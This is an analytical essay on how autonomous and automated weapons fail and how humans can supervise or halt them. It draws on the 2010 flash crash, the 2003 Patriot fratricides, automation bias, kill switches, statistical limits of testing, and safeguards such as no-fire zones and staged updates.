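The best-known case of competing automated systems triggering each other happened in the stock market on 6 May 2010. Prices were already falling because of worries about European government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., an investment fund began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas Scharre notes that such a sale would normally take several hours.

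The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) summarises how regulators explained the next few minutes. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell extremely fast, first bought many of the contracts and then began to sell them. They also passed contracts rapidly back and forth among themselves, which raised trading volume without bringing in many real buyers. The fund's program tied its selling to volume, so it sold faster. According to Christian Borch, who studies algorithmic finance, the Dow Jones index fell 998.5 points that day, equivalent to about a trillion dollars, and most of the drop took four and a half minutes.

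At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FIA, a futures industry association, explains that the safeguard is meant to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that prices then steadied and recovered, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing fits its explanation.

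The causes of the crash remain in dispute. According to the regulators' September 2010 report, the fund's program triggered it. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, later revised) concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market through high-speed programs. A senior official at one of the regulators said he was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that contributed to the crash. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined.

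Kirilenko and colleagues compared trading records from the day of the crash with those from the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The programs apparently kept following their usual rules when those rules made things worse. Testing each program separately might not have revealed the danger.

In June 2010, regulators approved a rule that stops trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Smaller crashes continued, and on one day in August 2015 such halts occurred more than 1,000 times. The rule limits the damage from interactions between trading programs but does not prevent them.

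### Opposing forces that react too fast for people

Specialists call the military equivalent a "flash war", and UNIDIR lists it among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons. Suppose two states in a crisis both patrol a border with armed autonomous drones that are allowed to return fire. One drone's software classifies an enemy drone's sharp turn as an attack, and the drone fires. Other enemy drones fire back, then send the attackers' positions to missile batteries that are also allowed to fire without approval. Within minutes, both sides have lost drones and missile crews in a battle that neither government ordered. Most of these would be unintended engagements with the enemy rather than fratricide, but a similar exchange could occur between allies whose drones don't recognise each other.

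The comparison with the flash crash is good in some respects. Armies, like trading firms, keep their software secret from rivals, so nobody can test beforehand how the two sides' programs will interact. Each side also has a reason to provoke the other's machines into mistakes. But an exchange can halt all trading at once, while war, as Scharre points out, has no arbiter to call "time out". An army that pauses only its own weapons leaves them exposed. Share prices also recovered within minutes, whereas deaths and destroyed vehicles would be permanent losses.

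Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A trading program can buy and sell thousands of times without using anything up, but a drone has to fly to its target and soon runs out of ammunition. This gives people more time to intervene, though probably not much when missile batteries are already within range of each other. A larger war would also require further decisions, such as sending in ground troops, which people would probably still make.

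An article on The Forge, an Australian military education site, argues that autonomous systems make unintended escalation more likely, but some of the evidence it cites suggests the opposite. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. If governments react the same way, a fight that destroys only drones may stay small. But the article argues that leaders may take greater risks with drones because no crew is in danger.

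Its best example of a chain reaction is from February 2018. An Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences. Russia eventually intervened and calmed the situation. The incident shows that the loss of one drone can lead to much more serious fighting, but people appear to have decided on the main steps, so it is weak evidence for escalation at machine speed. It also qualifies Scharre's point about the missing arbiter, because an outside power can sometimes restrain both sides, but only if the fighting lasts long enough for it to act.

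A flash war between patrols therefore seems plausible, but a full-scale war that starts this way is much more speculative. Even a short battle could have lasting effects if one side mistook a software error for a deliberate attack. In 1988, the United States shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. It insisted that the shootdown was an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate.

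### Whether networked weapons can catch each other's errors

Machines can also check a false report over the same links that spread it. *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 12 small robots with cheap cameras had to agree on the colour of a landmark while up to four of them tried to sabotage the result. The robots accepted a report only after enough others had voted on it, and they rejected every false proposal the saboteurs made. In a swarm of drones, a similar vote could stop one faulty member from sending the rest to a friendly convoy.

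The method's guarantee holds only if the faulty robots have no more than a third of the votes. A decision requires votes worth two-thirds of the total. If the requirement were higher, a faulty third could block decisions by not voting, and if it were lower, the same third could outvote the others and push through a false result.

Voting corrects independent errors but is poor at correcting shared ones. If each of 12 drones independently misidentifies a friendly vehicle 1% of the time, the chance that more than a third of them do so is about one in 13 million. If the vehicle's new cage armour causes each drone to misidentify it 90% of the time, the majority will almost certainly be wrong.

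A vote may even exclude the machines that are right. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that estimated how much of a floor was white. An earlier method ignored any estimate too far from the group's current average. When half of the original eight robots were faulty, they pulled the average towards zero, and the method then rejected correct estimates from working robots that joined later. Zakir and colleagues instead let the robots vote to expel suspect members, and new robots had to pass a test of reliability before they could vote. This kept the number of faulty robots within limits, but the swarm also expelled some working ones. If cage armour confused most of a fleet, a drone with a better sensor could look faulty to the rest.

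An army could instead let any one drone veto an attack. This would help if at least one drone had a different sensor or separately trained software. But if each drone recognises 80% of real targets and their errors are independent, three drones would all agree on only about 51% of those targets, and 12 drones on about 7%. An enemy who took over one drone could also block every attack.

Checking also takes time. The robots in *Swarm Oracle* averaged nearly seven minutes per trial, mostly because they had to drive to the landmarks and could exchange messages only at very short range. Drones with good radios would be much faster, but jamming could cut them off from each other when they needed to compare their findings. UNIDIR adds that backup systems can cause accidents, because they make the whole system harder to understand and encourage operators to take more risks.

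Even without voting, a network can carry an order to stop to every drone within seconds if a friendly column reports that its own side's drones are attacking it. This would work even if all the drones share the same fault, as long as the order comes from outside the faulty software and the drones are built to obey it.

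## Whether a person can stop the weapons in time

An order to stop can reach every drone in a network within seconds, but a person first has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to intervene and send the order. The weapons then have to carry it out. If any of these steps fails, the attacks continue.

| Step | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A sign of the error that reaches someone who is paying attention | The screen shows a confident but wrong label, or nobody is looking |
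| Understand | Enough information to tell a fault from a real enemy | The software gives no reasons, and other displays repeat its error |
| Decide | Authority to intervene, and time to use it | The crew has seconds, or fears that holding fire will cost lives |
| Send | A working link, or a person standing at the machine | Jamming, distance, or a weapon with no radio |
| Obey | A stop function that still works | The fault that misdirects the weapon also disables the stop function |

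All of this can happen in seconds if one person is watching one weapon. Scharre recounts an attack from the 1999 air war over Kosovo, in which the crew of an American F-15E was steering a weapon towards a suspected Serbian radar, using the picture from the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

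A large fleet leaves less room for delay. In the earlier example, 1,000 single-use drones search an area with 500 friendly vehicles, and a fault makes their software misidentify 90% of those they encounter. The next table shows the losses if every drone receives and obeys an order to stop.

| Time from fault to halt | Friendly vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 67 |
| 2 minutes | 122 |
| 5 minutes | 238 |
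| 10 minutes | 345 |
| 20 minutes | 437 |
| No halt within the hour | 497 |

Most of the delay will probably come before anyone sends the order to stop. If people need eight minutes to notice and understand the fault, one to decide and one to send the order, the army loses 345 vehicles. An instant radio link would save about 16 of them, while halving the first eight minutes would save about 79.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

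The best evidence on how people perform these steps in war comes from the Patriot air defence system during the invasion of Iraq. Its software classifies whatever the radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

A Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. (Scharre gives the date as 24 March.) The aircraft was descending towards its base after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile like the HARM, and the crew authorised a launch, which killed both airmen.

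*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover types from around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had probably lost power without warning the crew. A second set of IFF codes might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through another battery, and it lacked the full picture of the airspace.

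The crew had about a minute to decide, and nothing on their screen pointed to an error. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not how to recognise false alarms. The inquiry found that the software might have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

The American F-16 pilot who destroyed a Patriot's radar on 25 March had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system, according to the Defense Science Board (2005).

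After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. This let a battery stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how this precaution contributed to the second shootdown. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for decades and led the Army's study of its operators after the war.

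Just after midnight on 2 April, a Patriot battery in Iraq detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the order caused it to fire. There was no ballistic missile. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker, it found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

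The false missile had looked convincing. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a Texas television investigation that relies partly on unnamed Army sources, reports that several batteries appeared to be tracking it and that its predicted point of impact was the crew's own battery. Battalion headquarters confirmed the track. Data on the target's speed would have helped the crew tell an aircraft from a missile, but the interceptors launched before they could call it up.

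The agreement between batteries was probably weak evidence of a real threat. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create tracks of missiles that didn't exist. The batteries that seemed to confirm the threat may have helped create the false tracks.

### How often the Patriot was wrong

In the war, the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of their 11 engagements were fratricides. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, apparently including the F-16.

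The rate of mistaken shootdowns was tiny. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties, which works out to one such shootdown for every 20,500 sorties. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board thought the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it wanted operators to have more control.

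### Whether people caused the failures or contained them

Operators authorised the first shootdown and enabled the second. Army investigators, whom Scharre quotes, criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied.

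An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order on 2 April, because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair. He thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts that those who fired knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

Scharre accepts that the operators made mistakes but credits them with preventing mass fratricide. The record only partly supports this. Nobody stopped either interceptor, and the standby order that followed the first shootdown did not prevent the second one ten days later. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, withdrew their authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This worked, and the Patriots launched nothing more during the war.

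That halt was risky. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission to fire, so the order practically took the Patriots out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that they needed to stop. A commander deciding whether to halt a fleet of autonomous weapons during a battle would face the same risk and might hesitate because of it.

Ding puts more of the blame on the years before the war. Raytheon, the Patriot's contractor, left most operator feedback until the end of development, when it was too late to change the basic design. Testers and crews already knew about several of the weaknesses. Ding doubts that better operators could have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left crews too little time and information to overrule the software.

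Some warnings also failed to reach the people who needed them. Before the invasion, and weeks before the fault killed anyone, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told units in Kuwait, and the problem there might have been smaller if they had known.

### Whether an autonomous Patriot would have shot down more

Scharre's claim that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down far more friendly aircraft rests mainly on the Tornado incident. He regards the F/A-18 incident as so unusual that it was unlikely to happen again. But the Tornado was shot down because of a wrong classification combined with an IFF failure, which could well have happened again. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

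The incidents Riggs describes support this. Shortly after the F/A-18 was hit, the flight's lead aircraft also appeared as a ballistic missile on the radar of a battery about 100 miles to the south. Officers there had orders to launch but held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, the crew of the battery that had destroyed the F/A-18 saw 15 ballistic missiles on their screen at once. They had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed these tracks were friendly aircraft.

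A system that fired at whatever it classified as a missile would have engaged all 16 tracks. At two interceptors per track, as on 2 April, it would have fired 32. It might have destroyed fewer than 16 aircraft, because some tracks may have had no aircraft near them and the battery might have run out of interceptors. The account depends on anonymous sources, and none of the battalion's data recorders was working. An army would also be unlikely to leave a weapon it couldn't halt among so many of its own aircraft. Even so, people do seem to have prevented further shootdowns, although no one can say how many.

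The two crews that held fire had advantages that the Tornado's attackers lacked. One was farther from the supposed threat and had time to look at the data, and the other had just seen the system make a terrible mistake. Ding's doubts about better operators are most convincing when a crew has only a minute and no reason to suspect the system. Many crews would be in that position at the start of a mass fratricide, since a shared fault can affect their weapons before any of them has learned to distrust the software.

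### Why operators trust the machine

Automation bias is understandable when the software is usually right. Suppose a drone's software submits 100 vehicles for approval and 99 of them are hostile. An operator who approves everything makes one mistake, and one who inspects each picture carefully does a great deal of work to prevent it. After months of this, the operator may barely look. If new cage armour then arrives and half of the next 100 vehicles submitted are friendly, an operator who still approves everything will make 50 mistakes.

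According to Hawley, a long run of success leads operators to check less, and the rare moment that needs a person is hard to prepare for. The general who requested his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People cannot stay highly alert for long when nothing happens. They also lose track of what the machine is doing, so they notice an abnormal situation late and need more time to take over. UNIDIR cites aerospace research that similarly found automation can increase mental workload while leaving people less aware of the situation.

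People can notice a fault without understanding it. Scharre gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disabled its airspeed indicators, and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots recognised the loss within 11 seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. But they kept misreading its behaviour and put it into a stall, and all 228 people on board died.

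People don't always defer to machines. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew the computer system was new and thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Like the Patriot crew that ignored 15 missiles, Petrov had a reason to doubt the machine. Operators of a very reliable weapon have few such reasons, so improving the software could weaken supervision.

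Hawley's evidence comes from accidents, Army tests and long experience with one weapon. It explains how excessive trust develops but doesn't give the rate at which operators approve wrong targets, so it can't be used to calculate how many attacks operators would prevent. Hawley calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". The Army changed its training after 2003, and Patriot crews now learn to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

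Shared training can also lead operators to make the same mistakes. Any Patriot crew that had learned to trust the system without question might have approved the attack on the Tornado. Operators of a drone fleet who take the same course and see the same labels on their screens could approve the same wrong target, even though each decides separately. They would be more likely to disagree with a label if they saw the camera image first.

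### One operator and many weapons

Armies want one person to supervise several drones so that they can add drones without adding an operator for each one. The Polish technology magazine CHIP describes an American test with live warheads in which one soldier supervised three small attack drones as they struck separate targets at the same time. The soldier gave general instructions, and software from the company Auterion coordinated the drones. According to CHIP, this was probably the first documented lethal attack of its kind.

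Three drones may be manageable, but the workload rises faster than the number suggests. Assume that each drone asks for approval three times an hour and that an average check takes 30 seconds. If requests arrive at random and the lengths of the checks follow an exponential distribution, queueing theory gives the average time from request to answer:

time to answer = average check ÷ (1 − share of the operator's time in use)

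With 20 drones, the operator is busy half the time and takes one minute on average to answer a request, including the time it waits in the queue. With 36, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average rises to five minutes. With 40, the backlog grows without limit.

A shared fault can overload an operator without any increase in the number of drones. If the software starts submitting friendly vehicles as well as hostile ones for approval, and this doubles the requests, 20 drones produce as much work as 40 did before. Waymo's remote workers had a similar problem during the San Francisco blackout. Drones that need approval do no harm while waiting, but the operator will be under pressure to approve faster and look less closely. Supervised autonomous weapons do not wait for approval, so the backlog consists of attacks that nobody has checked.

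An operator who watches a whole group of drones could get an earlier warning of a fault than one who watches a single drone. In the example with the 90% fault, a group of 20 drones makes its first wrongful attack after about 40 seconds on average, far sooner than a single drone would. The warning depends on someone recognising the attack as wrongful. An army might do better to give the job of watching the group to someone who doesn't also have to approve targets.

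### A gun that waits for a person

The American C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) system protects military bases from incoming rounds. Its operator checks each target but does not have to aim the weapon. Radars detect and track the rounds, and the software marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. The operator then verifies that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The system engages the target only after the operator presses a button.

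Scharre recommends this division of labour. The software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the person can react to something the software's designers did not foresee. He compares the operator to the circuit breakers that pause trading on a stock market. Because every engagement needs a separate decision, one error doesn't automatically lead to the next.

This arrangement would be harder to copy for munitions that search for vehicles along a front. C-RAM operators protect one base and only have to tell incoming fire from aircraft, which look very different. An operator of loitering munitions may have to identify a muddy vehicle in a poor thermal image, and then another in an image from a different drone. Requiring a person's approval also guarantees little, since a person approved the Patriot launch that shot down the Tornado.

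Many defensive systems have a supervised mode because a large attack can leave no time for a person to approve each engagement. Hawley is pessimistic about supervision but still supports a high level of automation against large numbers of ballistic missiles. The case for skipping approval is weaker when the targets are slower. Scharre notes that having a person approve an attack on soldiers on foot would add little delay relative to how fast they can run.

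### What a weapon does when it loses contact

Between the fail-safe and fail-deadly settings, Scharre describes a middle one, fail-dangerous, for weapons that lose their link.

| Setting | Attacks targets a person approved earlier | Uses lethal force in self-defence | Chooses new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | No |
| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Yes, within limits | No |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

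Jamming pushes armies towards fail-deadly drones. An enemy with a jammer can protect every target that nobody has yet approved for a fail-safe drone to attack. A fail-deadly drone keeps hunting when it loses its link, so jamming it achieves much less. But the enemy then effectively decides when people lose control. By jamming a whole sector, it can make all the supervised weapons there fully autonomous at once, possibly when a fault has begun to misdirect them. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia avoided the problem of jammed links because they operated without a link.

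The Patriot incidents suggest that the fail-dangerous setting is riskier than it looks, because a weapon limited to self-defence can still attack friendly forces. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery that destroyed the Tornado was following its self-defence rules. The F-16 pilot also fired at what seemed to be a threat. A friendly unit can look exactly like an enemy if it locks its radar on to a drone or shoots at one by mistake.

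It can be hard to tell from a description whether a weapon is set to be fail-safe or fail-deadly. In the American test, according to CHIP, each drone would try to complete its task even if it lost all contact with the operator. This behaviour is fail-safe in Scharre's sense if the task is to hit a vehicle that the soldier chose, but fail-deadly if the task is to attack any vehicle of a certain kind.

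Scharre also argues that armies have options between a perfect communications link and none. Jam-resistant radios can still carry small amounts of data over short distances, such as a target's position and a single picture, so a person in a nearby vehicle could approve targets for drones farther forward. This would mean putting people closer to the fighting and buying better radios, which are easier to justify for an expensive aircraft than for thousands of cheap munitions. He accepts that fail-deadly weapons might sometimes pose less risk to friendly forces overall, for example if giving up the attack would leave troops undefended.

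### When the weapon ignores the order

Patriot crews could disable their equipment by hand, and Scharre adds that a wired connection does not depend on radio. An operator far from a drone can stop it only through software. Defense One notes that a software "kill switch" works only if the communications link still functions and the weapon still responds to commands.

The fault that misdirects a weapon may also stop it from responding. Suppose every stop order carries a timestamp so that an enemy cannot replay an old one. If a date error sets all the drones' clocks back by a day, they keep attacking after they should have stopped, and they reject the order to halt because it appears to be dated a day ahead. A hacker who gave the drones new targets would presumably also disable the stop function.

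Ordinary tests could miss a fault that disables both the targeting software and the stop function. If drones fail to stop when ordered one time in 100 during testing, the army might expect about ten out of 1,000 to continue after a halt order. That estimate assumes that the stop function fails independently of the targeting software. If one fault disables both in every drone, all 1,000 will continue, however well the stop function worked in tests on drones without the fault.

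A separate receiver could reduce this risk by cutting power to the warhead without going through the main computer. It would not share the computer's software faults, though jamming could still block the signal. A physical button, like the one engineers added to the Navy's drone boats after the towing accident, works only if someone is close enough to press it.

### Cutting the link to keep hackers out

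Scharre calls full autonomy a "strange choice" as a remedy for hacking. A weapon with no communications link can't receive false orders from an enemy, but malware can still enter during maintenance, and USB drives are notorious for spreading it through military computers. Without a link, an army also has no chance of regaining control after launch. An enemy might be somewhat less likely to get in, but could do much more harm if it did.

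The reply is persuasive if the link can stop the weapons. In the example with 500 friendly vehicles, a halt after five minutes reduces the losses from 497 to 238. To break even, cutting the link would have to prevent more than half of all such failures, including those caused by software errors unrelated to hacking. If people usually need 20 minutes to stop the drones, the losses fall only to 437, and cutting the link would break even by preventing about 12% of failures.

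An army could also keep a link that accepts only an order to stop. If the receiver were completely separate from the targeting software, an intruder could use the link to ground the drones but not to redirect them. Losing a whole fleet during an attack could still be a disaster, so commanders might be reluctant to install such a link.

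## What testing, built-in limits and rules can prevent

An order to stop cannot save vehicles that the drones have already destroyed, so an army would do better to find the fault before launch or to build the weapons so that the fault can do little harm. Researchers who study accidents disagree about how far either is possible.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" holds that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however carefully people run them. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, so the people closest to a problem need the freedom to work out what is happening. Tight coupling leaves so little time that someone at the top has to control the response. An organisation can't fully meet both demands, so Perrow expected accidents to keep happening.

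Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* describes a false alarm in 1979, when American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack. Training data had got into the system at the same time as a circuit in a ground station briefly failed, a coincidence that would have been hard to predict.

The theory fits cascades better than common-cause failures. Drones that act on one another's target reports form a complex, tightly coupled system. The munitions over the caged vehicles fail together without interacting, and better training images might have prevented their failure.

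The US Navy's submarine safety record is the usual counter-example to the strongest version of Perrow's theory, because a nuclear submarine is about as complex and tightly coupled as any machine. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy set up the SUBSAFE safety programme. It covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface after flooding, and it requires documented proof that each part meets its specification. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost only the USS *Scorpion*, in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

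Researchers call bodies like the submarine service high reliability organisations, and some have proposed them as a model for managing autonomous weapons. But according to Ding, part of their success comes from experienced people on the spot who are allowed to depart from procedure when something looks wrong. An autonomous drone has nobody aboard to do this. An army also couldn't afford to inspect 60,000 cheap drones as thoroughly as the Navy inspects a submarine. It could afford to inspect their software that thoroughly, because one inspection covers every copy.

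Ding thinks both schools start too late because they begin with the organisation that operates the finished machine. According to a study of military aviation mishaps that he cites, 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage. Armed forces have typically bought software in a fixed sequence of requirements, design, programming and testing, and consulted its users only near the end. By then a confusing display is expensive to change, and developers may never have learned how crews will use the system in practice. Ding finds this pattern in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the destruction of the Iranian airliner in 1988, and the 2017 collision of the USS *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors. He contrasts these cases with software used in the 2021 airlift from Kabul, where more iterative development reduced the risks.

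In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a timing error caused a Patriot missile defence system to miss an Iraqi Scud, which hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but a tenth can't be written exactly in binary, and the computer cut the number off after 24 digits. Each tenth was therefore wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of operation, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

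Restarting the computer would have cleared the error. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a patch, but nobody hurried to install it because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without a restart. The patch reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Any Patriot with the same software and running time would have had the same error, so this latent fault could have led to a common-cause failure. However, the error prevented the Patriot from intercepting an enemy missile and did not cause it to fire on friendly forces.

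Ding makes a good case that many military software accidents have ordinary causes that someone could have fixed. His argument is weaker as an answer to Perrow, because almost any cause looks fixable once investigators have found it. Ding accepts that even operators who are consulted well can't foresee every situation. Developers could not have photographed cage armour before it existed, but if they had talked to soldiers regularly, they might have learned that brigades weld things onto their vehicles.

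### How much testing can show

Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target on a fraction *p* of its flights, and testers fly it *n* times. If the flights are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*). This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Testers who see no failures in *n* flights can therefore be 95% confident that:

failure rate < 3 ÷ *n*

Testers would need three million flights without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million flights. With 1,000 drones in the air day and night, and each flight lasting an hour, this would take 125 days. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million flights.

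Testers would learn much less about a shared fault, even from such a huge programme. If they fly 1,000 drones together, they complete the three million flights in 3,000 missions. All the drones on a mission meet the same weather and vehicles, so each mission is close to a single test for a fault that affects every copy. The formula then shows only that a joint failure happens on fewer than one mission in 1,000. An army that flew one mission a day could still have a 31% chance of a joint failure within a year.

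Statisticians use a similar correction when they survey people from the same household, whose answers tend to be alike:

equivalent independent tests = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation)

In the beta-factor model, the correlation between two weapons' failures is close to beta. If beta is 0.1, flying 1,000 copies together measures the failure rate about as precisely as ten independent flights.

Testers who want to find shared faults should therefore vary the conditions more than the number of copies. If one in 100 of the conditions that the weapons will meet triggers a fault, 300 flights in randomly chosen conditions have a 95% chance of finding it. Each flight needs only one drone if those conditions always trigger the fault. That is far fewer than three million flights, but nobody can draw conditions at random from a future war. The F-22's testers, for example, missed a fault triggered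 by crossing the International Date Line. An enemy will also look for conditions that the testers missed. Ding cites Rebecca Slayton's finding that missile defence systems need very different software settings in real use from those in field tests.

Simulations can cover millions of flights and many kinds of weather, but they contain only the vehicles and conditions that someone thought to include. Each software update weakens the evidence from testing, because the earlier flights tested a different version. An army that updates its drones every month will never collect three million flights on one version, so it has to argue that each update did not affect anything important.

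### Limits on area, time and number of attacks

Testing will miss some faults, so engineers can also limit what a faulty weapon can do. The table applies several limits to the earlier example of 1,000 single-use drones, 500 friendly vehicles and a 90% fault. It leaves out ordinary mistakes by drones without the fault.

| Safeguard | Friendly vehicles lost to the fault |
|---|---|
| None | 497 |
| All drones stop after 30 minutes | 472 |
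| Only half of the drones have the fault | 409 |
| No-fire zones cover 80% of the friendly vehicles | 100 |
| Only a tenth of the drones have the fault | 98 |
| The fleet needs new permission after 50 attacks | 50 |

A limit on area can prevent attacks on friendly vehicles outside the search zone, even if the camera software misidentifies them. The limit relies on navigation instead of recognition, so the cage armour would not defeat it. However, a wrong coordinate or a shared navigation error would move the zone for every drone. The limit also restricts tactics, because the drones can't attack enemy vehicles that leave the zone and friendly troops can't advance into it until the drones have finished.

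A time limit saves few vehicles once a severe fault has taken effect, but it limits how out of date the planners' information can become. A friendly column moving at 30 km/h covers 15 km in half an hour and 75 km in two and a half hours, the Harpy's flight time. A zone that was clear of friendly troops at launch is much more likely to still be clear after half an hour.

A limit on attacks per weapon doesn't restrain a fleet of single-use drones, since each can attack only once anyway, so the limit has to apply to the whole fleet. An army could launch 50 drones at a time and check what they hit before launching more, or it could give the fleet permission for 50 attacks and make the drones wait for renewal. A drone that receives no renewal doesn't attack, so nobody has to get a stop order through. But an enemy could hold the fleet back by jamming the renewals, or use up the permission with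 50 cheap decoys.

Self-deactivation makes a weapon harmless after a set time, which protects people who later come across one that did not explode. A 1996 protocol to the UN convention under which states now discuss autonomous weapons sets limits of this kind for certain mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of them may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The battery is a good backup because it runs down even if the self-destruct mechanism fails. If a drone's timer and backup both relied on the same clock, a fault in that clock could stop both from working.

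### Staged updates and mixed fleets

An army can install an update on a tenth of its drones first and watch them before updating the rest. The security company CrowdStrike showed the danger of skipping this step in July 2024, when it sent a faulty update to its customers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed.

Releasing updates in stages works well for faults that appear quickly, but a summer trial would probably miss a fault that appears only in snow. Staging also delays repairs, and at Dhahran an earlier patch might have saved 28 lives. During the delay the army operates two versions of the software, and drones that share data may misread messages from drones running the other version. A sensible compromise might be to release urgent repairs quickly and new features slowly, although a repair can contain a fault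 too.

A mixed fleet serves the same purpose but uses different designs instead of different versions. Separately developed software shares more faults than chance would predict, so the benefit is smaller than it seems. Two designs don't help much even if their faults are independent. If half of the drones have the fault, 500 faulty drones still face 500 vehicles and destroy 409 of them.

Using ten designs reduces the loss from one fault to 98 vehicles but makes a fault more likely. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault on a given mission. With one design, the army has a 1% chance of losing 497 vehicles, or about five per mission on average. With ten, the chance that at least one design fails is almost 10%, and the average loss rises to nearly ten vehicles because 1,000 faulty drones run out of vehicles to attack, while 100 do not. But the chance of losing more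 than 250 vehicles falls from one in 100 to about one in 9,000, so a mixed fleet protects against a catastrophe even though it may increase ordinary losses.

Ten designs would also need ten sets of spare parts and training courses. If the army divides three million test flights equally among them, it can show only that each design's failure rate is below ten in a million.

### No-fire zones, IFF and the opposite error

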